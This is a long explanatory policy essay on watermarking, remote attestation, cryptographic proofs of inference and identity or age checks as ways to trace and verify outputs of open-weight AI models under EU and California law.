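- **A key on the developer's server.** The user's program sends a hash and asks for a signature. The key is safe, but the server has to trust the program's account of how the picture came about, and the user can change the program.
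- **A key the user creates.** The signature shows that the same key signed two files. It doesn't show which program made them.

Someone with an extracted key could label a real photograph as AI-generated to discredit it, or alter a picture the program had signed and sign it again to hide the change. The signature would be mathematically valid but would no longer be evidence of what the program had done.

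Keeping the key in hardware doesn't fully solve this, as Nikon found in 2025. A photographer showed that someone could use the multiple-exposure mode of its Z6III camera to get a valid signature on an image the camera hadn't taken, without extracting the key. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

### What the EU asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The duty does not cover source code. The maximum fines are the same as for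 providers of general-purpose models, but national authorities handle most enforcement.

Independent experts, including Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, drew up the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply. It generally asks for two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A watermark is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and very short texts don't need one.

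Three provisions make allowances for models that run outside the provider's control:

- Signatories must keep their signing keys confidential, except where the setting doesn't allow it, "for example in a local deployment scenario" (Sub-measure 1.1.1).
- Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. For open-source releases, it is enough to alert users to this as good practice in the documentation (Measure 1.2).
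- Developers of models are encouraged to build in a watermark at the model level, but they don't have to (Sub-measure 1.1.2).

The first draft, published in December 2025, was stricter on the last point. It would have had signatories encode marks in the weights of their open-weight models during training, so that companies building on those models would inherit the marks.

Dropping that requirement was defensible, because no mark that researchers have tested reliably survives fine-tuning. But it also gave up a modest benefit, since many people run a model exactly as they downloaded it or change it only by rounding its weights, and a mark in the weights would usually survive that. Under the final Code, a careful developer may still add a mark, but a developer that publishes only a model has little legal reason to.

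The exception for local keys is realistic, but the program must still sign its output, even if its key is easy to extract. A viewer who sees a valid signature therefore needs to know whether the key was on a guarded server or on somebody's PC. Certificates could carry that information. Without it, signatures made with poorly protected keys may reduce trust in those made with well-protected ones.

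Signatories to the Code have to offer a free detector, but they may restrict the one for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results may be misleading. Limiting access may prevent some careless accusations, but a person accused based on a watermark may have to ask an expert to check it.

### Who the provider is when a person assembles a system

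The duty to mark outputs falls on the provider of an AI *system*, but open-weight developers often publish only a *model*. A home user who downloads the weights and loads them into a separate chat program has put the system together, which raises the question of whether they have become its provider.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of a provider as a person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A provider can be a natural person, and the system can be free. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use. The Commission gives the example of a company or public authority that builds a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name.

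A private person who loads a downloaded model into a downloaded program is probably not a provider under the Act, because they have hardly developed a system or put it into service under their own name. A literal reading of the definition might still cover someone who builds a chatbot at home, and the Act's exclusion for personal activity doesn't clearly prevent this, because it covers people's duties as deployers, not as providers. If the user isn't a provider, the weights and the program came from different places, and neither came as a complete AI system, nobody may have a duty to mark the output.

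The answer is clearer when a company offers a ready-made program with a model inside. That company is the provider, even if everything runs on the user's PC. Releasing the program as open source doesn't change its duties under Article 50, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to that article. The accountancy firm in the tax case is also a provider if it builds its chatbot from the tax copy and runs it under its own name. It controls the decoder, so it can add an ordinary watermark without changing the weights.

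The firm could instead rely on a mark that the original developer trained into the model. The guidelines allow this, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, but the firm would have to show that the mark works. The tax fine-tuning might have stopped it from working.

A company can also become the provider of a new system by modifying someone else's generative system, for instance by training it on new data, and putting it into service under its own name. In describing this rule, the Commission doesn't mention the one-third computing threshold it uses for modified models. The hobbyist who uploads the tax copy as bare weights has supplied a model, not a system, so this rule probably doesn't apply to them.

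Article 50 separately requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest, but it exempts purely personal use. The European Commission says this exemption covers a person who makes deepfakes in a private capacity and spreads them on social media, as long as they don't regularly earn money from it. That person may still face penalties under other laws. Online platforms that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers, and the Commission merely encourages them to preserve marks.

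The guidelines aren't binding on courts. The European Commission approved their text in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but said it would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

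### California's different approach

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which became law in 2024, covers anyone who creates a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. They have to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system produces, and offer a free tool for detecting it. These rules don't cover text, so they wouldn't affect the tax copy. A second bill, AB 853, delayed the law's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

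The Act is stricter about licences than the EU's Code. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

This works fairly well between two companies with a contract. For an image model that anyone can download, the provider usually won't learn about the change, and revoking the licence won't stop the copy from running. Some common open-source licences also conflict with the rule. For example, the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms, and those terms don't require anyone to preserve a watermark. A provider covered by the Act would need a different licence, which might no longer count as open source.

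AB 853 also added duties for hosts, starting 1 January 2027. A website that lets Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. From the same date, large social media platforms and search engines must show users the provenance information they find in files, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. The EU's transparency rules don't impose comparable duties on hosts or platforms.

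The duty on hosts is easier to enforce than the duty to revoke licences, because the host can take down the file. But "knowingly" is open to interpretation. A host with millions of models can't be expected to know how each one behaves, though a detailed complaint about a particular model would make it harder for the host to claim it didn't know.

The rule is also hard to apply to bare weights. Only the surrounding software can attach metadata to a picture, and most image models have no watermark trained into them. If the weights have to meet the requirement by themselves, hosts may have to remove most of the image models they offer. If it is enough for a separate program to be able to add the disclosure, hosts can keep offering the weights to people who will never run that program.

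## What a deployer can prove about the model it runs

The accountancy firm in the tax case tells its clients that it runs the tax copy and that a filter checks every request. A watermark can't show that the filter was on, and the firm's signature on its own logs would add little evidence. In *FlashProve-Next*, the independent researcher Song (2026) dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

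Song lists several ways a provider can save money without customers noticing. It can answer with a smaller or older model, round the weights more coarsely than advertised, drop the earlier parts of a long conversation, or reuse a stored answer to a similar question. At the tax firm, a filter meant to block requests for help hiding income will sometimes block honest questions about allowances too, and an employee tired of complaints may switch it off.

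### How remote attestation works

Many recent server processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read, including the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three parties: the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. The chip can also sign a statement about which program is in the protected area. This is a *remote attestation*, and the firm could produce one as follows:

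1. The firm combines the program that runs the model, the filter and all their settings into one package. It publishes the source code, so that anyone can build the same package and compute its hash.
2. The processor loads the package into the protected area and hashes it. The result is the *measurement*.
3. The weights are usually too large to measure this way, so the measured program hashes them as it loads them.
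4. A client's software sends a fresh random number, which stops the firm from replaying an old statement.
5. The processor signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number with a key that its maker installed.
6. A verifier checks that the key really belongs to a chip from that maker, then compares the hashes with the published ones.

If the model runs on a graphics chip, that chip needs a protected mode and an attestation of its own.

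RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, names the roles. The firm's machine is the *attester*. The client, who has to decide whether to trust it, is the *relying party*. The *verifier* examines the evidence for the client. It depends on an *endorser*, here the chip maker, to vouch for the signing key, and on a *reference value provider* to publish the hashes that a correct set-up should produce.

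One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the firm both runs the verifier and publishes the reference values, its clients again have to trust the firm's word. Open weights help because the host, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, can publish their hash. The firm could pay an outside security company to read the rest of the package and vouch for it.

### What the measurement leaves open

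A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded this code and these weights, but not that the model is safe. The chip will also sign the hash of a copy with all its refusals removed.

Whether the attestation covers the filter depends on what the firm put in the package. If a settings file outside the package can switch the filter off, the attestation looks the same whether the filter is on or off. If the measured program can only send answers that have passed through the filter, the attestation is good evidence that the filter was on. Someone still has to read the code to find out which is true, and test whether the filter catches anything.

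A basic attestation also doesn't refer to any particular answer, so the firm could attest one program and send clients the output of another. To prevent this, the protected program can create a signing key when it starts and include the public half in the attestation. It then signs each answer together with hashes of the question and the system prompt, and clients compare those hashes with what they sent and received. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that links the model, inputs, system prompt and output in this way. The design hashes the weights only once, at start-up, and signs later statements with such a key because getting a new hardware attestation each time would be slow.

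This protects a client who checks the signature on every answer, but it does less for a regulator who wants to know whether the firm applied the filter for every client. The firm might run an attested server for clients who ask and an ordinary one for everyone else, and the first server's attestations would not reveal the second. The regulator would have to compare the number of signed answers with a separate count, such as the firm's invoices.

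### Why it matters who owns the machine

Attestation requires the client to trust the chip's design, its firmware and the maker's handling of its keys. Song counts this as a drawback, and adds that attestation ties customers to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The tax client may still be better off trusting Intel, which has no interest in whether the accountant's filter is on, than trusting the accountant, who does.

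Physical access to servers is the harder problem. In 2025, researchers who had it broke this protection and produced false attestations that passed the standard check.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to prevent such physical attacks. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fix. AMD did issue fixes for a different flaw, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also required physical access and fell outside the protection AMD advertises.

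The makers' position is reasonable for the use they had in mind, in which a customer rents a machine in a guarded building where attackers can't reach it. If the firm rents its server, it can't touch the hardware either, so it would need help from inside the cloud company to produce a false attestation. But if the server is in the firm's own office, the firm under suspicion has unlimited physical access to the machine and a reason to cheat. The same is true of a home user.

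*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that an attestation should also cover *custody*, meaning who physically controls the machine, which most attestations don't. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the essay points out that someone who runs it at home gets an attestation just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's attestations do show that a machine is in its cloud, but outsiders can't match the measured code to the source code that Microsoft publishes. Amazon's Nitro system has one signature that leads back to Amazon, but it lacks the encrypted memory of the other two. The essay concludes that customers of all three end up trusting the cloud company.

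*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's proposed partial remedy, a signed statement that names the owner of a particular machine. A verifier can check this statement alongside the attestation. If the firm rents the machine from a cloud company that signs such statements, its clients learn that someone else has custody. But if the firm owns the machine, the statement names the firm, and the risk from its custody remains.

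Few customers can request this kind of proof today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google and Amazon sell the building blocks but don't offer attested answers through their main AI services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature. It rates the technology as near-term and estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years. A firm that uses open weights doesn't have to wait for these providers, since it can load the model into a rented protected machine itself.

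### Proving the arithmetic

Another approach uses cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware. The firm publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that binds the firm to them as a hash would. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer from that question. The client can check the proof without running the model.

It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it. A method published by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s gives the idea. Suppose the firm says that multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. If each has *n* rows and columns, repeating the work in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and test whether

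*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes only about 3*n*². If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and *C* is wrong, the two sides agree with a probability of at most 1/*p*. With a prime of about two billion, a false result almost never passes, and a second random list makes it rarer still. For *n* = 5,000, the test takes less than a thousandth of the work.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to every step of the model and let the checker work from the commitment instead of the matrices. The random numbers come from hashing what the firm has already committed to, so the firm can't choose its figures after seeing the test.

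The method needs exact whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals. A model's results can change slightly with the software or with the number of requests a chip handles at once, and one changed token alters everything after it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) deals with this by converting the model into a version that uses only integers. A fixed program does the conversion, so anyone with the open weights can repeat it and recompute the commitment.

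The firm would have to serve this integer version, since the proof doesn't cover the original. For the model Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. That is a real loss, though many of the changed tokens may be harmless alternatives. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

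Proofs have become much faster to produce in 2026. In March, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reported that the best systems added up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them.

If the tax copy were a model of this kind and the firm handled 500 requests of that length a day, the day's proofs would cost $32 and keep one chip busy for about 13 hours. Each proof takes up 135 mebibytes, so together they would fill about 70 gigabytes. A client's computer would need 19 seconds to check one proof on a single processor core. A small firm with a few demanding clients could manage that, but a company with millions of users would need some 40 times its present computing power.

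Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a second system from the same month, FlashProve, which also keeps the weights secret. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one data-centre chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is under 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The overhead was 72 to 94 times the ordinary computing per chip. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick.

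Those speeds are at or beyond the fast end of the range others have published. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares earlier systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Solberg's result is equivalent to 0.023 seconds per token and FlashProve's to 0.009, though the models and chips differ.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't cover the random choice of tokens and that it accepts a truncated reply as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped, but its proofs reveal information about the weights. This doesn't matter for weights that anyone can download, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak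 a private copy that the firm had fine-tuned. At 500 proofs a day, that would take 40 days.

FlashProve is also a prototype. Its developers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match.

Neither system proves that the firm's filter ran, because both cover only the model's arithmetic and the filter is a separate program. If the filter is a small language model, the firm could in principle also prove that the filter ran correctly and that each answer goes out only after the filter approves it. Each addition makes the proof larger, whereas remote attestation covers both the model and the filter with little extra overhead.

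A proof removes the worry about a second machine, at least for the answer it covers. Song explains that what is proved is a correct computation, whichever chip performed it. Even if the firm used a borrowed laptop, a valid proof shows that the answer is the one the committed model gives.

Song also objects that no busy provider serves an integer version, and proposes proving a random sample of the ordinary calculation within set rounding limits. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and always pass. These settings would catch a firm that answers with a cheaper model throughout, but a firm that mixes two models could stay below the limit. Lowering the share that can go undetected to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

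### Cheaper checks that can miss

Most clients would be content with a check that usually catches cheating, and don't need a chance of error below one in a billion. Open weights make this less strict check easier because the checker can have its own copy of the model.

One kind of test needs no help from the firm. A checker sends the same question many times to both the firm's service and a reference copy of the model, then compares how often each answer appears. Suppose the reference copy of the tax model recommends a certain deduction 60% of the time and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the firm has switched models completely, asking 100 times will normally reveal it, because the 20-point gap is about four times the random variation. If the firm sends only one request in 20 to the cheaper model, the gap shrinks to one percentage point, and reaching the same confidence requires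 asking nearly 40,000 times. The firm may also recognise a test that repeats a question thousands of times and answer it with the right model.

Other methods check the model's internal values. In TOPLOC, the provider records features of the numbers in the model's layers while the model answers. The checker then runs the question and answer through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers, allowing for rounding. Song accepts that checks like this work when the checker has the weights, the full text and the random seed, but notes that customers of closed services lack them. For the tax copy, an auditor can download the weights, and the firm would have to disclose only its system prompt, its settings and the seed. Most clients don't own a suitable machine, so they would have to trust the auditor.

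*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the checker's work further. The provider commits to every intermediate number, and the checker then inspects a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. A full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their scheme adds less than 1% to the provider's time for a Llama 2 model and doesn't require the client to own a graphics chip.

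The savings come from a weaker guarantee. The path method assumes that models which behave differently also produce measurably different internal numbers. Experiments can support this assumption but not prove it. A single check can also miss a cheating firm, but if each check has a 10% chance of catching it, 50 independent checks will catch it 99.5% of the time. Repeated checking works well for a client with a long-term contract, but not for a person who asks one question about a home office.

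### Audits inside protected hardware

An auditor who repeats the firm's calculations needs the clients' questions, which contain details of their tax affairs. The auditor could repeat them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the protected program processes the questions and releases only the result.

Large models don't fit easily into protected memory, and providers often split them across several machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests replaying them in pieces. During normal operation, the provider commits to the numbers that pass from one block of the model to the next. An attested program later reruns selected blocks and checks that each one's input matches the previous one's output. The provider has to keep these records for every answer because it doesn't know which answers will be audited.

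The same approach covers fine-tuning. The person who made the tax copy could have an attested program replay parts of the training and confirm that the training started from the original chat model and used the stated data. That would be better evidence of origin than a similarity score, but only a modifier who wants to be believed would do it.

An auditor could also use a TEE to run secret safety questions against the measured weights and have the protected program sign the score. Besides identifying the model file, this would tell the client something about how the model behaves, which ordinary attestation does not. The score would hold only for those questions, and the warning about custody also applies if the firm owns the machine.

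### Chips with built-in guarantees

All these methods work only if the deployer wants to take part. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, are a proposal to build the checks into AI chips, so that a chip could refuse or limit work that breaks agreed rules. Gomes wants to base open-weight policy on such chips, which would also log training runs and restrict where in the world the chips can operate. An international body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system.

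Gomes doesn't claim that hardware would be enough, and concedes that it doesn't create an institution that anyone is accountable to. A log of a training run is useful only if someone has the authority to read it and act on it.

One objection is that the guarantees would be expensive, because manufacturers would have to design them, protect them against owners with physical access, and replace the chips already in use. The episode with Intel and AMD shows that current products are far from providing that protection. Another objection is that some buyers would avoid the new chips. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months, and a warning that people who can't get the best chips will use larger numbers of weaker ones.

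A chip that distinguishes permitted models from forbidden ones also raises a surveillance concern, because it has to monitor what its owner is doing, and nearly all owners are doing nothing wrong. A narrow design might report only the size of a computation or whether the model is on an approved list. But once the chips are in place, a government could require them to report more.

Whoever can update the chips' instructions could switch off a rival's computers or ban a model for political reasons. Gomes values open weights because they make poorer countries less dependent on a few powerful states and companies, and reports that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. A chip scheme run by those two would restore that dependence through the hardware, and a country couldn't avoid it by downloading a different model. The proposed international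 body is meant to prevent this, but the chip makers would still be subject to their own governments.

Constantin reports that Anthropic sees FlashProve as a way for regulators to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. FlashProve runs on existing hardware and doesn't let anyone switch the chips off. But a proof covers only the work a provider chooses to prove, so a regulator would also need to know how many chips the provider has and how busy they are.

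### A promise with a penalty

The firm can also make the claim in its contract. Such a signed statement is called a *legal attestation*, and it is persuasive because the signer loses something if the claim is false.

In a useful warranty, the firm would identify the weights by their hash and the filter by its version, and promise that every answer goes through both. The firm would also have to report any failure within a few days, let an independent auditor inspect the system without notice, and pay a fixed sum for each day of breach. The fixed sum matters because clients might otherwise recover nothing in ordinary damages. The client who got the wrong answer about a home office lost money, but a filter against hiding income would not have stopped that answer, so its absence did not cause the loss. The firm and its clients can't simply pick an enormous sum, because courts in some countries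 refuse to enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

Even a large payment for breach has little effect if nobody can detect the breach. Suppose switching off the filter saves the firm €2,000 a year in complaints and staff time, and an audit has a 10% chance of discovering it. A firm that cared only about money would keep the filter on only if the payment exceeded €20,000. If signed answers or frequent checks raise the chance of discovery to 80%, a payment just over €2,500 is enough. The technical methods and the warranty therefore work better together. The client can also use a signed receipt in court as excellent evidence of what the firm claimed, even though it is poor evidence that the filter was on.

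A real accountancy firm that lies to clients risks more than the payment. Its professional body could discipline it, and a false public claim might break consumer-protection law. The operator of an anonymous website that offers the same tax copy has neither worry, so the site's warranty would be worth very little even if the wording were identical.

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that those who run open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity from the provider for harmful or inaccurate outputs. They also take over the monitoring and safeguards that a hosted service might have supplied. If the firm has to pay a client because of a fault in the tax copy, it probably couldn't recover the money from an uploader it knows only by username. A company that hosts the model for the firm may offer a contract with some protection, but then the firm no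 longer runs the model, and what it can promise clients depends on what the host has promised it.

The table compares the methods, including what they offer a private person who runs a model at home.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the client trusts | Cost | Does a private user have a reason to take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote attestation with signed answers | The measured program, filter and weights produced this answer | Chip maker, whoever checked the code, whoever has the machine | Suitable hardware and careful set-up, then little per answer | Only to convince someone else, who has to accept that the user has the machine |
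| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights give this answer to this question | The mathematics and the checking software | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing for the answer itself | Only if someone will pay for a proven answer |
| Statistical check | The model is probably the named one | The checker, and evidence that other models give different results | From about 1% extra to a second run of the model | No, the user already knows which file is running |
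| Audit inside protected hardware | Selected past runs or training steps were correct | Chip maker, auditor, whoever has the machine | Records of every run, plus replay of the selected parts | Perhaps, if they publish a modified model and want others to trust it |
| Chips with built-in guarantees | The chip did only permitted work | Chip maker and whoever sets the rules | New chips and an authority to oversee them | No, the owner gives up control |
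| Contract warranty | Nothing directly, but the client has a remedy if it is false | The firm's honesty and ability to pay, and the courts | Legal work, audits, and payment after a breach | No, there is no client |

A device maker can check the model for the user, whether or not the user wants it to. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a phone or similar device that checks for a watermark in the model's weights from inside a protected area and blocks any model that doesn't carry it in full. The check is meant to stop a reseller from secretly replacing the maker's model, which would protect buyers too, but it would also stop an owner from installing the tax copy.

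A private person accused of passing off a model's text as their own might want proof. None of these methods would help the person who wrote the home-office post by hand, who would need to show that no model on any machine produced it. The methods can only show that a certain model did produce a text.

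## Tying use to an identified person

An attestation or a proof identifies a model, but someone harmed by an output usually wants to know who used the model. With a reliable record of who downloaded the tax copy, ran it or posted its answer, it would matter less that nobody can prove what happened on the machine.

Someone could ask for identification at four points:

| Point | Who could check | What a successful check proves | What gets around it |
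| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading weights | Host or developer | This account holder received the file | A copy from anyone who already has it |
| Renting computing power | Cloud company | This customer opened the account | A stolen login, a reseller or a computer at home |
| Setting up a device | Maker of the operating system | Whoever set up the device entered, or proved, certain facts | A borrowed device or a different operating system |
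| Publishing an output | Platform, or a reader who checks a signature | The holder of this account or key published it | A borrowed account, a stolen key or a site that doesn't check |

Only the check at publication concerns a particular output. The other checks connect a person to a file or a machine but don't show what the person did with it.

### Downloads and rented machines

Hugging Face lets developers restrict access to a model. People then have to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms, and the developer can approve each request by hand. Most models have no such restriction, and contact details don't prove a person's identity.

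In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download the model without Meta's approval, so the list of approved researchers no longer showed who was using it. A developer could put a different fingerprint in each approved copy, which might identify who leaked it but not who used the leaked copy.

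Identity checks on people who rent computers would work better for the largest models, because hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home. Cloud companies already collect payment details, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers as well. But such checks don't show what a customer runs, and they miss the small models that fit on a home PC, which account for most downloads.

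A stolen login can also cause records to identify the wrong person. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected login details that paying customers had left exposed publicly and used them to get into the customers' accounts on hosted AI services. The group resold this access with instructions for making harmful pictures, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

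### When a hosted service doesn't know its users

Hosted services can check customers' identities, as Casper and colleagues point out, so they have the best chance of knowing who their users are. But in June 2026 it emerged that even a leading provider couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next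 day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Online services don't normally hold enough information to establish a person's nationality. A French student in Boston may have an American address, payment card and internet connection. Even a French passport wouldn't prove that its holder counts as foreign under US export rules, because those rules don't normally treat permanent residents as foreign.

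With several months' notice, however, a hosted AI service could check nationality by collecting identity documents, as banks do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written after the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of current users, so more notice wouldn't help it. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

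### California's age signal

California has tried to build an age check, though not an identity check, into the device itself. The governor signed the Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, on 13 October 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025, *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections*). From 1 January 2027, an adult who sets up a computer or phone has to enter the main user's age or birth date, which the operating system converts into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.

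When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer has to request the user's age bracket. The law then treats the developer as knowing it, so the developer can't claim to be unaware that children use the app. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each child affected by an intentional one.

Nobody has to check that the age is true. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis *AB 1856* (2026) that asking for a birth date "provides no real verification", since a child can lie. But it saw problems with stricter methods. Asking for documents would spread sensitive data across many platforms and shut out people who have none. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires a lot of data and is least reliable near the age limits.

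AB 1043 relies on parents to enter the right age when they set up a child's device. A child who borrows a parent's laptop will appear to be an adult, and the law imposes no liability for this. The maker of an operating system is also not liable for a wrong age signal if it made a good-faith effort to comply.

Open-source developers had a different objection. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the law makes sense for Windows or Apple's iOS, where one company runs the accounts and can build the signal. But volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, and those versions may have no central accounts. In *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation* (2026), the Open Source Initiative and three other bodies warned that such laws could shut down small projects and leave only large companies able to comply.

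The developers of DB48X, software for pocket calculators, had already decided that it was "probably an operating system under these laws" and forbidden residents of California and Colorado to use it. Ageless Linux, the project that reports this, itself refuses to comply and distributes tools for removing age reporting.

In February 2026, Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1043, introduced AB 1856 to amend it. One version would have extended the rules to browsers and websites, but legislators dropped that part. Shortly before the Assembly first passed the bill on 28 May, they added an exemption for open-source operating systems. EFF, an American digital-rights group, called this a meaningful improvement.

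The exemption is now law. The Assembly gave final approval on 27 August by 69 votes to none, and the governor signed the bill on 10 September, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy, which reproduces the final text in *AB 1856* (2026). The definition of an operating system provider now excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. Read literally, this could exempt Microsoft too, because it distributes some open-source applications, but a court is unlikely to accept that reading.

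Colorado's governor signed a similar law, *Senate Bill 26-051*, on 3 June 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2028. heise online's *No age check for Linux* credits Carl Richell, who runs the Linux computer maker System76, with drawing attention to the issue. It also calls the two states' exemptions virtually identical.

The California and Colorado exemptions are worded differently, however. Colorado's applies only if the distributor places no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. A phone maker that published all its code but sold phones that blocked modified versions might qualify in California but not in Colorado. But Colorado also exempts developers of open-source apps and excludes code repositories, while California exempts only operating system providers. An open-source chat program in an app store may therefore have to request the user's age bracket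 in California but not in Colorado.

Neither law would do much to identify the private person in the tax case. On a Windows PC, a chat program from an app store would receive a signal that its user was an adult, but the signal wouldn't include the user's name or which model they ran. On most versions of Linux, the program might receive no signal. The weights are probably outside both laws, since a file of numbers isn't an application.

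Exempting open-source systems costs the age rules little, because anyone who is free to change an operating system can remove the age signal.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

California's signal reveals little about the user, but it depends on somebody typing the truth. A digital credential can provide better evidence without revealing a name. To prove that someone is over 18, it could work like this:

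1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person's documents. It signs a digital record containing their birth date and linked to a secret number on their phone.
2. A website asks whether the person is at least 18.
3. The phone creates a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the person holds a record signed by this issuer, with a birth date at least 18 years ago.
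4. The website checks the proof using the issuer's public key. It doesn't learn the birth date or the name, and the issuer doesn't learn which website asked.

In August 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed using this technique to prove that someone is a real and distinct person. They called such proofs *personhood credentials*, in a paper of the same name. They worried that AI would make it cheap to run huge numbers of convincing fake accounts. The cryptography builds on David Chaum's work in the 1980s.

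The proposal has two basic requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link a person's activity across different services, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

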